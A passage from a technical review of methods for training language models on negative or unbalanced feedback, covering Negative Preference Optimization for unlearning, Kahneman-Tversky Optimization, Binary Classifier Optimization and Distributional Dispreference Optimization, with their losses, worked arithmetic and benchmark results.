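Unlearning has no preferred answer to provide any cancellation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss and deleted the term for the preferred answer. What remains is the loss of Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), averaged over the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

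As the unwanted output's probability approaches zero, so does the loss, which cannot go lower. The gradient is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so W is 1. Once the output has become a hundred times less likely, W is 0.02 with β = 1 but 0.77 with β = 0.1. A small β can still suit long answers, because their probabilities fall very quickly. If each of 50 tokens becomes half as likely, the whole answer becomes about 10¹⁵ times less likely, and W at β = 0.1 drops to 0.06. As β approaches zero, W approaches 1 throughout training and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

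NPO slows the drift away from the original model but does not stop it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, assuming at least as many parameters as forget examples and little overlap between the examples. Under gradient ascent, the weights move a distance proportional to the number of steps. Under NPO, the distance grows with the logarithm of that number, because the updates shrink exponentially with the distance already covered. For comparison, a process that moves at speed 1 covers 1,000 units in 1,000 steps, while one whose speed is e^(−s) after a distance s covers log(1,001), or about 6.9 units. The proof does not extend to large language models, for which the evidence is experimental.

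The reference model in the NPO loss constrains training less than a KL penalty does. It is used only to measure how far the probability of the unwanted answer has fallen. The loss has no term for any other answer, so NPO can still damage good outputs. Distributional Dispreference Optimization, a closely related method from the same period, adds the model's own answers to limit this damage.

### Results on invented authors

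Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark built around 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each. Because GPT-4 invented the authors, no model can have learned about them in pretraining. The experimenters train a model on all 200, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. They also train a second model on only the remaining authors, to represent the ideal result of unlearning.

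TOFU measures forget quality with a statistical test that compares how strongly the two models favour true answers over false ones. The score is a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the underlying distributions were the same. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A score near 1 means that the test found little difference, but it doesn't prove that the models are alike. A second measure, model utility, combines performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

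When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then deteriorated rapidly. A developer could stop early, but the best stopping point varied between tasks without a recognisable pattern. With 5% to forget, only NPO-based methods passed the 0.05 threshold. With 10%, Zhang and colleagues had to add a retain loss (ordinary training on the authors the model should keep) for NPO to both pass the threshold and preserve most of the model's utility.

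*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later tested several methods on the 5% task. The last column below shows how closely the model's answers overlap with the correct ones for the authors it was supposed to keep, where 1 is a perfect match. NPO and SimNPO, the paper's variant of it, both include a retain loss.

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap on kept authors |
|---|---|---|---|
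| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | under 10⁻⁸ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | under 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Training on "I don't know" | under 10⁻⁸ | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

NPO had a good utility score despite a large loss, mainly on the material most similar to what the model was forgetting. Overlap on the kept authors fell by half, while overlap on questions about general world facts fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. Training on a complaint about one medical answer could similarly harm good medical answers while hardly changing the score on a general benchmark.

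The retain loss protected utility and, up to a point, improved forgetting. In the 10% task, forget quality improved when Zhang and colleagues raised the loss's weight from 0 to 2, but a weight of 5 made it worse. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, and a retrained model would likewise give well-formed answers with invented facts. With a retain-loss weight of 12, NPO could forget 90% of the authors while keeping forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55. Because these best results come from training that includes good examples, they support using an anchor more than they support negative-only training.

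### Forms of collapse

The unlearning experiments include several distinct kinds of damage, and a single score seldom distinguishes them.

Gibberish is the most obvious damage. After gradient ascent, Zhang and colleagues' model answered "narr narr narr" to every sample question they printed, including who the first president of the United States was. With a retain loss added, the model named George Washington but then trailed off into variations on "narrative narrator". Such a model reveals nothing about the authors it was trained to forget, but it fails the forget-quality test because a retrained model would answer in normal sentences.

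An otherwise fluent model can also repeat itself. Fan and colleagues found repeated text in some of NPO's answers about forgotten authors. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis, links repetition to the same downward updates that make the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers fall together.

Unlearning can also make a model collapse by scattering probability instead of concentrating it. *ReLearn* (2025) examined the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning. In a Llama 2 model that had several plausible candidates, NPO pushed down the top token and the runner-up took its place. Gradient ascent went further, suppressing one leading token after another until the probability was scattered over random tokens. In a Gemma model with a single dominant candidate, suppression flattened the distribution directly. The four-option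 arithmetic explains why the runner-up takes over, as B does after five steps against A. It doesn't explain the scatter, because B should then keep its lead as long as training penalises only A. In a real network, the same weights produce every token's logit in every context, so penalties can spread to tokens that no example marks as bad.

When a model collapses into one stock answer, the cause tends to be a badly chosen replacement answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer to questions the model was meant to forget. Even with a retain loss, the model replied that it did not know who the first American president was. BlenderBot's developers had the same problem with a stock reply that changed the subject.

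Finally, a model can stay fluent and make things up. In one example, the fact to be forgotten was that an author's father was an occupational therapist and her mother a meteorologist. After training with NPO and a retain loss, the model's confident answer was that her parents were a blacksmith and a midwife. TOFU rewards this, because a model that had never read about the author might guess in the same way. But if a user had complained about a factual error, the model would have replaced it with another error.

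### Faults that remain in NPO

Some of NPO's weaknesses follow from the weight it gives each example. Fan and colleagues point out that this weight is close to 1 for every example in the first pass over the data, so NPO at first behaves like gradient ascent and the model loses utility early. NPO also unlearns some answers much less well than others. Forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers, 0.58 on the shorter half, and close to zero on answers that the original model had strongly memorised. NPO measures progress by how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value, which does not show whether the answer is now unlikely.

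SimNPO drops the reference model and uses the answer's own log-probability divided by the answer's length. It did slightly better than NPO on TOFU and much better on a benchmark of real books, where the score for knowledge that the model should keep fell from 67 to 24 under NPO and to 48 under SimNPO. With a loss of 19 points, even SimNPO is far from a clean deletion. It also held up better than NPO when Fan and colleagues tried to restore the forgotten material by training on a fifth of the forget set.

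A deeper problem is that NPO lowers the probability of a particular string of words, whereas a developer usually wants to remove its meaning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) sampled alternative answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. The most likely ones were mostly paraphrases of the text to be removed, and both gradient ascent and NPO initially shifted probability towards them. Gradient ascent later destroyed the paraphrases along with everything else. Under NPO the paraphrases stayed more likely than before, so the model kept giving the same information in other words. This is the concentration effect again, but here the likely answers that gain probability are other versions of the bad one.

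*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) makes the related criticism that NPO never specifies how much the model should forget or what it should say instead, and that its fading weight can leave unwanted knowledge in place. A model can also still produce an answer that unlearning has made unlikely. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that unlearned models still reveal what they were meant to forget when they draw tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

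It is less clear how far the one-step analysis applies to a whole training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues went back through saved versions of models from earlier in training and calculated whether the next update would make the fully trained model's answers more or less likely. They did this separately for the part of the update that raised the probability of outputs and the part that lowered it.

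For NPO on TOFU, the updates pointed towards the final answers at every stage measured. Lowering probabilities alone can therefore move a model in a consistent direction, even though nobody has specified one. That direction isn't necessarily good, since a model moving steadily towards gibberish would show the same pattern.

In DPO, the role of the negative part changed during training. On questions from the training distribution, the preferred answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers. On related but unfamiliar questions, the negative part at first pushed the model away from its final answers and later pushed it towards them. Removing the negative part early lowered the quality of the finished model, so the early push away had been useful. Wang and colleagues conclude that Ren and Sutherland's account correctly describes a single update but can mislead when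 researchers use it to explain an entire run with both good and bad examples.

Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in two reinforcement-learning methods that sample fresh outputs during training, GRPO and the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In both, updates from good outputs moved the model towards its final answers throughout training, while updates from bad outputs steadily opposed that movement. They interpret this as preserving alternatives for the model to try. The step against A has the same effect on a small scale, since it shifts probability from a frequent choice to all the other options. Researchers who penalise a model's own wrong answers in mathematics rely on this effect.

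## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization with nine tenths of the good examples removed

Most feedback logs contain some praise, even when complaints far outnumber it. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on such a log directly. Each example is a prompt, one answer and a label of good or bad, and the good and bad answers can come from different prompts. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away 90% of the good answers, gave the rest more weight, and still got a better model than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) produced from complete pairs.

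Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, such as what they already have. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than equal gains. In experiments with gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO keeps these features but replaces money with a log-ratio.

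### The loss

For an answer y to a prompt x, the implied reward r is the log-ratio of policy to reference model, which starts at zero. Training should make it positive for good answers and negative for bad ones. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the two models, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. The value of an example is then

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

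and the loss for that example is its weight, λ_D or λ_U, minus v. Plotted against r, the value is an S-shaped curve, steep near the reference point and flat far from it on either side. A larger β makes it flatten sooner. The weights λ_D (for desirable examples) and λ_U (for undesirable ones) are both 1 by default.

Calculating z₀ exactly would require fresh samples from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues reuse the answers already in the batch, pairing each prompt with the next prompt's answer. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. For example, log-ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2 give a z₀ of 2. The original pairs would give a worse estimate because people often picked those answers as clear examples of good or bad, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme.

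The reference point z₀ discourages changes that make a type of answer more likely regardless of the prompt. If training makes a good answer more likely by making all long, cheerful answers more likely, the mismatched answers become more likely too, so z₀ rises along with r and the example's value stays the same. The value improves only if the answer becomes more likely for its own prompt in particular.

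### Why the push on a bad answer fades

The gradient of the loss for one example is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mp\,\lambda\,\beta\,s(1-s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad s = \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big)$$

with a minus sign for a good answer and a plus sign for a bad one. Training moves the weights against this gradient, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. The factor s(1 − s) sets the strength of the push. It peaks at 0.25 when r equals z₀ and approaches zero as r moves away in either direction.

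The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the probability of a bad answer, relative to the start of training, with β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0. It includes gradient ascent and NPO, the two unlearning losses, for comparison.

| Log-ratio of the bad answer | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 1 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
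| −50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An answer of 100 tokens reaches a log-ratio of −20 when each token becomes 18% less likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line, so that the strength of each example's update never faded. Training then applied plain gradient ascent to bad answers and ordinary fine-tuning to good ones. A 7B model trained this way scored 6.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 52.6 under standard KTO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 42.0 instead of 53.5. The scores were lower even though half of the training examples were good answers.

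The first row of the table shows that KTO pushes less against a bad answer once that answer has become much more likely. It also pushes less towards a good answer that has become very unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as an advantage with noisy feedback, since an example that the model gets badly wrong may have the wrong label. Wrong labels are a real concern in thumbs data, as crowdworkers disagreed with about half of the dislikes on BlenderBot 3. However, KTO also neglects difficult examples that are correctly labelled. Where that is a problem, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller β and more passes over the data.

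### The reweighting rule

With ten bad answers for every good one and equal weights, the bad answers supply about ten times as much of the total push at the start of training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. For a 1:10 ratio, a developer would leave λ_U at 1 and set λ_D between 10 and 15.

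The rule comes from trial and error, not theory. On deliberately unbalanced samples from three collections of human preferences, a weighted ratio of 4:3 worked best, whichever label was rarer. On UltraFeedback, a collection of answers graded by GPT-4, 1:1 worked best. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, recommends a ratio between 1:1 and 4:3. The wrong weights can greatly reduce performance even when the data is balanced. On UltraFeedback, halving λ_D lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it lowered the score to 45.3.

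The rule gives slightly more weight to gains, although Kahneman and Tversky found that people weigh losses more heavily. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect this is because most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they penalise bad ones, and they suggest giving losses more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic text. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites KTO's loss-averse weighting to support a broader claim that a "bad" label excludes a region of possible answers, while a "good" label only weakly indicates one point. But KTO's default weights are equal and its recommended ones favour good examples, so its results are poor evidence for that claim.

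### Discarding 90% of the good answers

The main experiment used Llama-7B and the same three collections of human preferences, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues split the pairs, labelling the preferred answer good and the rejected one bad. They then discarded a growing share of the good answers at random and kept every bad one. With 90% discarded, one good answer remained for every ten bad ones. They set λ_U to 1 and λ_D to 13.33, which gives a weighted ratio of good to bad answers of 4:3.

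GPT-4 judged the resulting models by comparing their answers with the kind that fine-tuning would have used as targets. The KTO model still beat the DPO model, despite training on only 55% as many answers. Most of its bad examples no longer had a good answer to the same prompt, so the side effects of making bad answers less likely and good ones more likely could not cancel as they do in a DPO pair. The fading push and a small, heavily weighted set of good answers were enough to train the model without that cancellation.

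However, DPO was easy to beat at this model size. In an earlier comparison of methods, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that preference training improved models of up to 7B parameters virtually no further than fine-tuning on preferred answers had. The experiment therefore shows that KTO without most of the good examples did about as well as DPO with the full set, but it gives little idea of how much either method improved the model.

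A second experiment checked whether KTO benefited from data that had started out as pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, one of the three collections, and kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly 4 points each way, so the ranking is uncertain. Human judges saw a clearer gap between KTO on all the data and DPO, 72.9% to 62.1%. The experiment makes it unlikely that KTO depends on pairs, but it did not test a heavy skew towards bad answers.

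### How real feedback differs

The experimenters removed good examples at random, so the remaining ones had the same mix of topics, lengths and difficulty as the original set. They also knew exactly what fraction they had removed. This is a milder form of data loss than when satisfied users leave no feedback, which introduces selection bias.

The bad answers also differed from most answers that users complain about. Each was the less preferred of two, so it could be a decent answer that lost to a better one. A user who clicks thumbs-down has usually seen only one answer and either found something wrong with it or wants to cause trouble. A developer can therefore learn little from the experiment about training on answers that are mostly wrong, offensive or off topic.

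Results with real feedback have been weaker. In the two studies of feedback in users' messages, KTO brought small or mixed gains, which errors in detecting that feedback may partly explain. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, still repeat the claim that KTO can handle extreme imbalances, but their experiments compare a new method only with DPO and a related loss.

### A test on a diffusion language model

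In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) removed good and bad examples in turn. A diffusion language model starts with an answer of only masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in parallel instead of from left to right. Computing the exact probability of a whole answer is impractical for such a model, so the researchers used an estimated lower bound on the log probability in the KTO loss. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on a public set of about 13,500 labelled answers. With all the data, GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the original in 65.9% of comparisons, with ties split equally.

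They then discarded some of the good examples in one series of runs and some of the bad examples in another, each time choosing weights so that λ_D n_D = λ_U n_U. Performance fell in both series, but losing good examples hurt far more than losing bad ones. Since the weights compensated for the number of missing examples in both series, something other than that number must explain the difference.

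One possible explanation is the lack of variety among the remaining good answers. Counting a good answer ten times gives it the weight of ten answers but adds no new topics, facts or phrasing. The size of the dataset matters because if half of its 13,500 answers were good, keeping a tenth of those would leave fewer than 700. Variety may matter less among bad answers, since the original model already writes acceptable text and needs to be steered away from relatively few faults.

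The researchers' choice of reference point may also have contributed. They replaced z₀ with the batch's average log-ratio, which raised the win rate on the full data by 5 to 9 points over having no reference point. But each batch held eight examples, and at a ratio of 1:10 about 47% of batches would contain only bad ones. In those batches, the average falls together with the bad answers' log-ratios, so the examples stay near the steep middle of the curve and training keeps pushing the answers down almost as hard. Standard KTO prevents this because its reference point cannot fall below zero. Scarce good examples might therefore do less harm under standard KTO, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

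### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, arrived at a similar method without drawing on psychology. Their method, BCO, uses the log-ratio multiplied by β as the score of a classifier that separates good answers from bad. The usual loss for such a classifier, binary cross-entropy, is −log σ(a) for a good answer with score a and −log σ(−b) for a bad answer with score b. Each term involves a single answer, so the training data doesn't need to be paired.

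The link to DPO takes one line of algebra. For a pair with these scores, the DPO loss is −log σ(a − b), which equals log(1 + e^(b−a)). The two classifier terms add up to

$$\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})\big] = \log\big[1 + e^{\,b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b}\big]$$

The classifier loss is always larger than the DPO loss because it has two extra terms, e^(−a) and e^b. Making the classifier loss low enough therefore makes the DPO loss low too.

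The guarantee is weak when the extra terms are large. Suppose both answers have become less likely, with a = −1 and b = −4. The gap is 3 and the DPO loss is 0.05, but the classifier loss is 1.33, nearly all of it from the good answer's negative score. Jung and colleagues reduce the excess by subtracting a reward shift δ from every score, where δ is halfway between the average score of the good examples and the average score of the bad ones. In this example δ is −2.5, and the classifier loss drops to 0.40.

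The shift δ serves the same purpose as KTO's reference point, but it can be negative. Jung and colleagues argue that the average log-ratio over the training answers has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model, and that KTO's floor at zero therefore hinders training. But the floor is useful because without it, if the log-ratios of all the good and bad answers fall by the same amount, δ falls with them and the BCO loss does not change. Like DPO, BCO can therefore reach a low loss while good answers become less likely.

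BCO also treats difficult examples differently from KTO. With a shift of zero, its term for bad answers is the NPO loss multiplied by a constant, so its push follows the NPO column in the table above. It pushes hardest on bad answers that have become more likely, whereas KTO pushes less on them. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO for developers who want to use every example. KTO may be safer for a log full of mistaken or malicious clicks because it gives difficult examples little weight, but no experiment in either paper settles this.

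### How BCO compares with KTO and DPO

Jung and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4o as the judge. On two datasets of pairs, KTO and the classifier loss without the shift both improved on the fine-tuned starting models but usually fell short of DPO. BCO, which includes the shift, roughly matched DPO in most cases.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found the opposite ranking of KTO and DPO. The two studies used different models and data, and one may have compared the methods under fairer settings than the other. Jung and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, apart from the number of passes over the data, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually works best with a learning rate two to ten times that of DPO.

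A third dataset, HelpSteer2, came closer to ordinary feedback. Most of its prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users shared, and each answer has a helpfulness score on a five-point scale. Jung and colleagues counted only the top score as a thumbs-up, which made about 39% of the labels good. This was a mild skew, with about 1.6 bad answers for every good one. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones. A label on a single answer can carry information that a pair lacks, because a pair always has a winner, even when both answers are poor.

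### Topics that attract mostly complaints

The argument connecting BCO to DPO assumes that good and bad labels come from the same mix of prompts. If users mostly praise poems and complain about code, the classifier can lower its loss by learning that code is bad, without learning what separates working code from broken code.

The first version of the BCO paper, from April 2024, included a correction for this, which the 2025 version leaves out. Jung and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the label would be good. They then multiplied the loss on each bad example by

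$$w(x) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}$$

If prompts of a certain kind get a good label 20% of the time, each bad label they get has a weight of 0.25. When good and bad labels are equally common overall, the weighted bad examples then have the same mix of topics as the good ones.

For their test, Jung and colleagues took GPT-3.5's answers from UltraFeedback and labeled those with the top helpfulness score thumbs-up and the rest thumbs-down. The labels were balanced for several groups of prompts but mostly thumbs-down for question answering and standard language tasks. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and measured how often its answers beat GPT-3.5's.

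| Training loss | Win rate against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Classifier loss alone | 12.2% |
| With the reward shift | 13.8% |
| With the prompt correction | 14.8% |
| With both | 16.2% |

The gains are modest and depend on a good estimate of w. The full method reached only 14.6% when the estimate came from a single classifier instead of an average of eight. In a separate test, Jung and colleagues made prompts from certain tasks appear mainly as bad examples. At one setting, both KTO and uncorrected BCO made the model worse on one of the two task groups, while corrected BCO improved it. An uneven mix of prompts can therefore harm the model even when the total weights of good and bad examples are balanced.

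The correction gives complaints the least weight on the topics where they are most concentrated, which may be where the model most needs to improve. If a topic has complaints and no praise, w is zero and the topic has no effect on training.

### Where weights run out

With no good examples, no weight can satisfy the reweighting rule, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. KTO then reduces to a penalty on bad answers that weakens during training, much like NPO, unless the developer adds an anchor, such as the model's own outputs in Distributional Dispreference Optimization.

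When developers don't know how users chose which answers to rate, the problem is harder to notice because the KTO rule still produces a weight. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and the log shows 10 likes and 90 dislikes. There may have been 100 good answers and 900 bad ones, with users rating a tenth of each. Or there could have been 800 good answers and 200 bad ones, with users liking 1.25% of the good ones and disliking 45% of the bad ones. Both cases produce the same log, and Morandi and Viswanathan use outside knowledge of response rates to tell them apart. To represent all 1,000 answers fairly, a like should count as much as one dislike in the first case and 36 in the second. The KTO rule prescribes between 9 and 13.5 in both, because it balances the total weights of likes and dislikes without estimating how many good and bad answers went unrated. A reward model trained on labels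 balanced this way will also misjudge how common good answers are unless the developer corrects it.

A large weight on likes also magnifies the effect of every mistaken or unusual like. If a share p of raters approves of an answer and the rest disapprove, the net push on it under KTO is proportional to λ_D p − λ_U(1 − p). With equal weights, training makes the answer more likely only if a majority approves. With λ_D at 13.33, it does so once 7% of raters approve. This is sensible if nine tenths of the likes were removed at random, as in the Llama experiment, but it is a serious error if 93% of users really dislike the answer.

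Propensity weighting addresses selection by dividing each label's weight by the estimated chance that such an answer would be rated. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) compares it with uncorrected training on three datasets, measuring how much of the variation in answer quality the reward model explains. With weighting, the share rose from 55% to 59% on one dataset, stayed at about 15% on another, and fell from 12% to 6% on the third. The paper attributes the limited benefit partly to the method's treatment of unrated answers as bad. Even with perfect estimates, propensity weighting can only increase the weight of existing labels, so it cannot supply labels for a kind of good answer that users never rate.

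## Distributional Dispreference Optimization: training on harmful answers alone

Reweighting helps only a developer who has some good answers and trusts their labels. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argued that the labels in safety datasets are often unreliable, and they discarded every answer that annotators had preferred. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), uses human labels only to identify harmful answers and trains the model towards answers it generated itself.

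### Harmful answers among the preferred ones

Safety datasets usually contain pairs of answers to risky questions, such as how to bug a roommate's laptop, and an annotator marks the less harmful answer in each pair as preferred. If both answers explain how to do it, DPO still trains the model to give the preferred one.

Duan and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University whose annotators also label each answer safe or unsafe. Both answers are unsafe in 47% of its pairs, so at least 47% of the preferred answers are unsafe by the dataset's own labels. Exactly one answer is unsafe in 37% of pairs, and both are safe in 16%. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version in which annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but when both answers are harmful, the one judged more harmless is still harmful. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety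 Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and it judged 82% of the preferred answers unsafe. Only 16% of the pairs combined a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one.

Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset has a similar problem. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations that annotators had preferred as less harmful. They classed 43.7% as harmful and another 44.5% as harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for instance by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The model declined or explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8%. Annotators were asked to judge only which reply was more harmful, so they could end up preferring a string of punctuation marks.

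Rejected answers are not always bad either. In the same Anthropic dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that 87% of rejected answers were safe, probably in large part because annotators judged most of its pairs on helpfulness. In one pair, a user asked for a senator's home address, and the annotator preferred a reply that began with "Sure" to a refusal. Training against rejected answers from this dataset would therefore suppress some refusals. Duan and colleagues avoided this problem by using only answers that annotators had labelled unsafe.

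Those labels contain errors too. An automatic toxicity classifier flagged only 47% of the answers labelled unsafe, compared with 41% of all answers in the dataset. Either the classifier misses many harmful answers or many of the labels are wrong. Duan and colleagues leave the problem of noisy negative labels to future research.

Developers who have a safety label for every answer can also correct the preference pairs. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) describes SafeDPO, which swaps the two answers if only the preferred one is unsafe and discards the pair if both are unsafe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, that would discard nearly half the data. D2O can still use those pairs because it needs only one unsafe answer from people.

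### The loss

For a prompt x, let y_l be the harmful answer and y_1 to y_K the model's own answers. With h standing for a log-ratio, as in the DPO loss, the loss averaged over the harmful answers is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2O}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\cdot\frac{h^-(y_1)+\dots+h^-(y_K)}{K} \;-\; \alpha\,h^+(y_l)\right)$$

Training raises the fraction, which is the average log-ratio of the model's own answers, and lowers the last term, which is the log-ratio of the harmful answer. The constants β and α weight these two terms. The formula allows two reference models, a more harmful one for the model's own answers (h⁻) and a more helpful one for the harmful answer (h⁺). The main experiments used the original model for both and set α and β to 0.1. With these settings, the loss is the DPO loss with the preferred answer's log-ratio replaced by the average over the model's own answers.

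Suppose four of the model's own answers have log-ratios of 2, 1, −3 and 0, which average 0, and a harmful answer has a log-ratio of −10. The gap between that average and the harmful answer's log-ratio is 10, and the loss is 0.31, down from 0.69 at the start of training.

Averaging over several answers penalizes collapse. Suppose training turns one of 11 answers into a stock reply, with a log-ratio of +5, while the log-ratios of the other ten fall to −20. The average drops to −17.7, which raises the loss unless the harmful answer has become even less likely. The NPO loss would not reflect this drop. However, as with DPO, the D2O loss can still fall while good and harmful answers both become less likely.

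The effect of the average depends on where the model's own answers come from. If they come from a distribution q, the expected log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

When the unmodified reference model generates the answers, q equals π_ref and the right-hand side can't rise above zero. It reaches zero when the policy is unchanged, so the average only keeps the policy close to the reference model. When q is a better-behaved distribution, the right-hand side is largest when the policy imitates q, so the average also teaches the model what to say.

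Duan and colleagues chose a q that gives less harmful answers. They wrote 11 "moral instructions" and put each one in front of every prompt. Most told the model to avoid dangerous, illegal or prejudiced content. One asked for an answer suitable for children, and another for the tone of a caring friend or therapist. With 14,016 prompts, this produced 154,176 answers. The researchers removed the instructions for training and testing, so the model had to learn to answer that way without being told. They also sampled some new answers during training, at increasingly long intervals.

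A simpler alternative would be to pair the harmful answer with each of the model's own K answers and use ordinary DPO. Both methods update the model in the same direction at the start of training. Later, DPO pushes up the least likely of the model's own answers hardest, whereas D2O pushes up all K equally. If the model ignored an instruction and wrote something harmful, training will tend to make that answer less likely, and DPO will then push it back up more strongly than the others.

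Duan and colleagues also support averaging first with a theorem, which says that it never gives a lower preference probability than averaging DPO's probabilities for the separate pairs. The proof needs σ to be concave, which is true only for positive scores. With scores of −1 and −3, averaging first gives a probability of 0.12 and averaging afterwards gives 0.16. The evidence for averaging therefore comes from the experiments.

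### Results on Alpaca-7B

The main experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a model that follows instructions but has no safety training. One reward model scored answers for harmfulness (lower is better) and another for helpfulness (higher is better), neither on a fixed scale. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with Alpaca's. General knowledge was measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

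| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate over Alpaca | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.6 |
| Gradient ascent on harmful answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% | 38.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1% | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on instructed answers | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% | 27.0 |
| DPO, 14,000 pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% | 38.6 |
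| DPO, all 297,000 pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% | 37.8 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% | 38.7 |

D2O produced the least harmful model, although DPO on the full dataset used about 21 times as many human-labelled pairs. Two college students rated answers to 200 test prompts without knowing which model had written them. They also found D2O less harmful than full-data DPO, and about as helpful.

Ties don't count as wins, so a low win rate doesn't necessarily mean many losses. One variant of D2O won 21.8% of its comparisons with Alpaca and did at least as well in 80.2%, so it tied in about 58% and lost in about 20%. This makes it roughly Alpaca's equal.

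Gradient ascent seems to have changed the model very little, since helpfulness barely moved and MMLU scores did not fall, though Duan and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic unlearning. Their version also trained the model on truthful answers to prevent collapse, which may explain why it stayed intact.

### What the ablations reveal

To find out which parts of D2O mattered, Duan and colleagues removed them one at a time.

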